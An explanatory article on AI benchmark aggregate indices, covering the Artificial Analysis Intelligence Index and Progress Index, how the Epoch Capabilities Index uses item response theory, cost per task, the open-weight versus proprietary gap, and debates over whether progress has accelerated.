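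Extra effort is still expensive. Artificial Analysis has published the average cost per index task since version 4.1, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it rises from $0.98 at low effort to $10.04 at max. As with GPT-5, the last increase in effort can add very little to the score. According to Artificial Analysis' *All Releases*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 under version 4.3 at its second-highest setting, at $2.31 per task, and 53 at max, at $3.26 per task, which is 41 per cent more.

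Costs, like scores, can't be compared across versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task at max effort rose from $3.26 to $6.24 when version 5.0 was introduced, because the new tasks take more work. Costs also differ widely between models within one version. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes of computing time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Sol scores eight points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 but matches GPT-6 Astra's 57 at about 15 per cent of Astra's cost.

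### The gap between open-weight and proprietary models

Many people use the index to judge how far open-weight models are behind the best proprietary ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The gap between the leading proprietary model and the leading open-weight model was 3 points under version 4.3 of the index and 12 points under version 5.0.

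A laboratory can't fall nine points behind overnight. The Artificial Analysis announcement doesn't name the two models behind the 3-point gap, so new releases may have contributed, but the results on individual tests suggest that the new selection did most of it. The leading open-weight model under version 5.0 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the leader overall was Claude Opus 5.5. Multiplying the difference between them on each test by that test's weight shows where the 12 points came from:

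- Terminal-Bench-Science: 59 per cent against 34, with 15 per cent of the weight, makes 3.8 points.
- HLE-Diamond: 68 against 37, with 10 per cent of the weight, makes 3.1 points.
- FrontierCode 2.0: 46 against at most 28, with 15 per cent of the weight, makes at least 2.7 points.
- CritPt v2: 61 against 45, with 10 per cent of the weight, makes 1.6 points.

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and all four were new or revised in version 5.0. The other five tests have half the total weight but add at most one point. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model.

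The more likely explanation seems to be that the proprietary models are better at difficult scientific work, which had less weight in version 4.3. Open-weight laboratories may instead have trained their models on public tests, which would explain lower scores on private ones, but the two largest differences are on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public.

The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights when version 5.0 came out. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 and trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 26 points.

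## How aggregate indices are used to track progress over time

The Intelligence Index can rank models at a single date but can't show how fast they improve over several years, because its tests keep changing. A chart of GPT-5's published scores, for example, would make the model appear to get worse.

Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, dropped the Intelligence Index from its chart of leading models in November 2026 because version 5 gave scores only to the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. Globaia switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The ECI puts models from different years on one scale, even if they have no tests in common.

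### How the ECI links different tests

The ECI is based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It lets examiners compare students who sat papers of different difficulty, by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In the ECI the models are the students, and each benchmark counts as one question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the approach at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

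performance = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- **performance** is the score, from 0 to 1, that a model should get on a benchmark.
- **C** is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.
- **σ** is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

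A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks of the same difficulty can have very different slopes, meaning that scores rise faster with capability on one than on the other. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

An example with invented numbers shows how the links work. Suppose that there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models:

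| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

With a slope of 0.1, a score of 73 per cent means a model is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27 per cent means it is 10 points below. The easy benchmark therefore puts Middle 20 points above Old in capability, and the hard one puts New 20 points above Middle. New must then be 40 points above Old, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that New would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark and Old would score 5 per cent on the hard one.

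The comparison depends on Middle's scores. If Middle had scored 82 per cent on the easy benchmark, New's lead over Old would grow from 40 points to 45. Epoch AI reduces this reliance on one model by using many overlapping results. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get an ECI score, because scores near the top or bottom of a test are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

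Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, so the method doesn't force newer models to score higher.

### What a score of 150 means

Benchmark results determine only how far apart models are, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has meaning only in comparison with other scores, and a model that scores 150 is not 15 per cent better than one that scores 130.

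The effort setting behind GPT-5's anchor score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed. When the index launched, Epoch AI told a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort. A later table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* labels it "GPT-5 (high)". Epoch AI now uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all effort settings, so the 150 may combine results from several settings.

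Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds results, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, scored 148.75 in that earlier table and 147.51 in September 2026. GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition, so its lead over o3-pro doubled. Differences of a point or so are therefore no more reliable on the ECI than on the Intelligence Index.

### The Progress Index

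Artificial Analysis launched its own measure for comparisons over time, the Progress Index, alongside version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The firm's *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability, based on the firm's own evaluations. The firm still uses the Intelligence Index to rank current models.

The charts of the Progress Index show each model only at its highest-scoring effort setting. This is a sensible way to show the most a model can do, and the ECI does something similar, but the charts hide how much the result costs. GPT-5, whose Intelligence Index score varied widely with effort, would appear as a single point. The line could also go up without a new model if a laboratory let an existing one reason for longer.

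Artificial Analysis deals with part of this problem in separate charts, which track how the cost and time per task change for models that reach fixed levels on the Progress Index. Readers can then see whether a given level of capability is getting cheaper, as well as how high the best models score.

### GPT-5 against the trend

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The table compares five record-setting models with that trend, using data from 1 September 2026.

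| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 145.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | None (fixed) | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 154.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 162.0 |

GPT-5's score was almost exactly on trend. It scored 2.9 points higher than o3, about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, but came out nearly four months later. The gain was smaller than expected for that interval because o3 had been ahead of the trend.

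The ECI broadly agrees with the Intelligence Index, where GPT-5's lead over o3 was within the margin of error. But the lead looks more secure on the ECI, because even the top of o3's interval is 1.5 points below GPT-5. The lead over o3-pro is less certain.

Ho and colleagues got a similar result on their original scale, where GPT-5 at high effort scored 2.65 and o3 scored 2.51. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so the difference equals about three months of progress. The ECI grew out of the same work, so the two results are not independent.

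The ECI also supports Artificial Analysis' launch-day comparison with the jump from GPT-4o to o1. That jump was about 13 ECI points, more than four times GPT-5's gain over o3.

GPT-5.1 scored two points higher than GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index but slightly lower on the ECI, at 149.6. Its ECI interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8, so it could be either better or worse than GPT-5.

By November 2026 the highest ECI score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia. Epoch AI's September trend, extended to the middle of November, gives 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that interval, but one model is not enough to show that progress has become faster.

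### What researchers have used the indices for

Aggregate indices can be used to look for changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reported that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did a similar calculation inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 with the company's own version of the ECI. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models had been improving by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 since then. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other laboratories' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

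The Intelligence Index has also been used to estimate how quickly developers reduce the training compute, or number of arithmetic operations, needed to reach a given level of capability. For each of a series of index scores, such as 30, 35 and 40, an online analysis from the end of 2025 identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold each year in the median result and 57-fold in a weighted average. The author's own estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

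Epoch AI had estimated only about a six-fold reduction each year from the *Rosetta Stone* data. The estimates may differ mainly because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, while the online analysis included them. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but it doesn't show how little compute a laboratory could have used to reach that capability first.

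Changes to an index can make forecasts hard to check. The online analysis also forecast that some model would score 65 a year later with a twentieth of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored about 66 in September 2025. By then Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3, on which the leading models started at 53, so the published scores could no longer show whether the forecast was right.

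A third use is to measure how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, covering April 2024 to October 2025. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. For open-weight models, it estimated an improvement of about three-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

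The online analysis found that the price per token fell much faster, by a median of 37-fold a year. But newer reasoning models often use many more tokens to answer a question, so the price per token exaggerates the saving. *The Price of Progress* gives a better guide to what a user would pay.

### Estimated scores and influential models

Some of the older Intelligence Index scores in these studies are estimates, and Artificial Analysis has not explained how it makes them. A critic of the online analysis objected that the early part of its trends therefore came from an unknown source. The author replied that using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which the firm had tested, gave much the same results, with a median of about 17-fold a year and a weighted average of about 71-fold. This supports the overall finding but doesn't make any single estimated score more reliable.

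The ECI has a related weakness, because developers may report only favorable results for their models. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI would understate how far those models trail the best proprietary ones.

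Another critic argued that the result of the online analysis was due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both took an unusually large amount of compute to train, which would make later models look efficient. The author reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

The estimates still varied between capability levels, from about 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45. The trend at 50 was based on only two models. The analysis is decent evidence that the resources needed to catch up fall quickly, but a precise figure such as 57-fold deserves little trust.

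### Different abilities in one number

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. They chose one for simplicity, and it predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

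The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. In August 2026, the best models were above every group of humans on the science scale, including committees of experts, but still below human experts on abstract puzzles, which an average of the two scores would hide. The four scores also predicted left-out results better than a single score did.

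However, there is barely enough data to support it. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a result, so the researchers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. Epoch AI offers a more modest alternative, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

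*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found improvement on every observable dimension, and the trend was almost always linear. This suggests that the rise in general indices reflects broad improvement, not just gains in a few skills. However, the study used only text and no agentic tasks, and its questions were too easy to measure the best models well.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

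A steady rise of 14 points a year means steady progress only if every ECI point represents the same gain in capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure can support such a claim. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first is 50 per cent better.

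The ECI's S-shaped curve doesn't solve this problem, because Epoch AI chose the curve. The curve treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50 to 73. A different curve could fit the results just as well and space the models differently. According to the essay, though, most reasonable curves would produce a similar overall picture and differ only in the details.

The more serious objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many tests introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. By the author's calculation, their average slope is about 1.5 times that of older tests. Part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 could therefore come from the choice of tests.

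Epoch AI can point to METR's time horizon as evidence of an acceleration, since it also began to rise faster in 2024. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The author replies that METR's measure joins short, simple tasks to longer ones and may have the same flaw. Neither WeirdML, a single benchmark, nor the study of 18 dimensions showed an acceleration. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether there was one, and the author calls the case against it far from conclusive.

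The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. If every minute counted equally, that update would be a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. On the ECI, it was worth five points, or about four months of normal progress. The two measures are compatible, because Epoch AI found that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

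This objection applies less to the comparison between GPT-5 and the trend than to claims about many years of progress, because the comparison depends mostly on models released within a few months of each other. Stretching the scale smoothly would move o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro together, and GPT-5 would still be between the other two and close to the trend.
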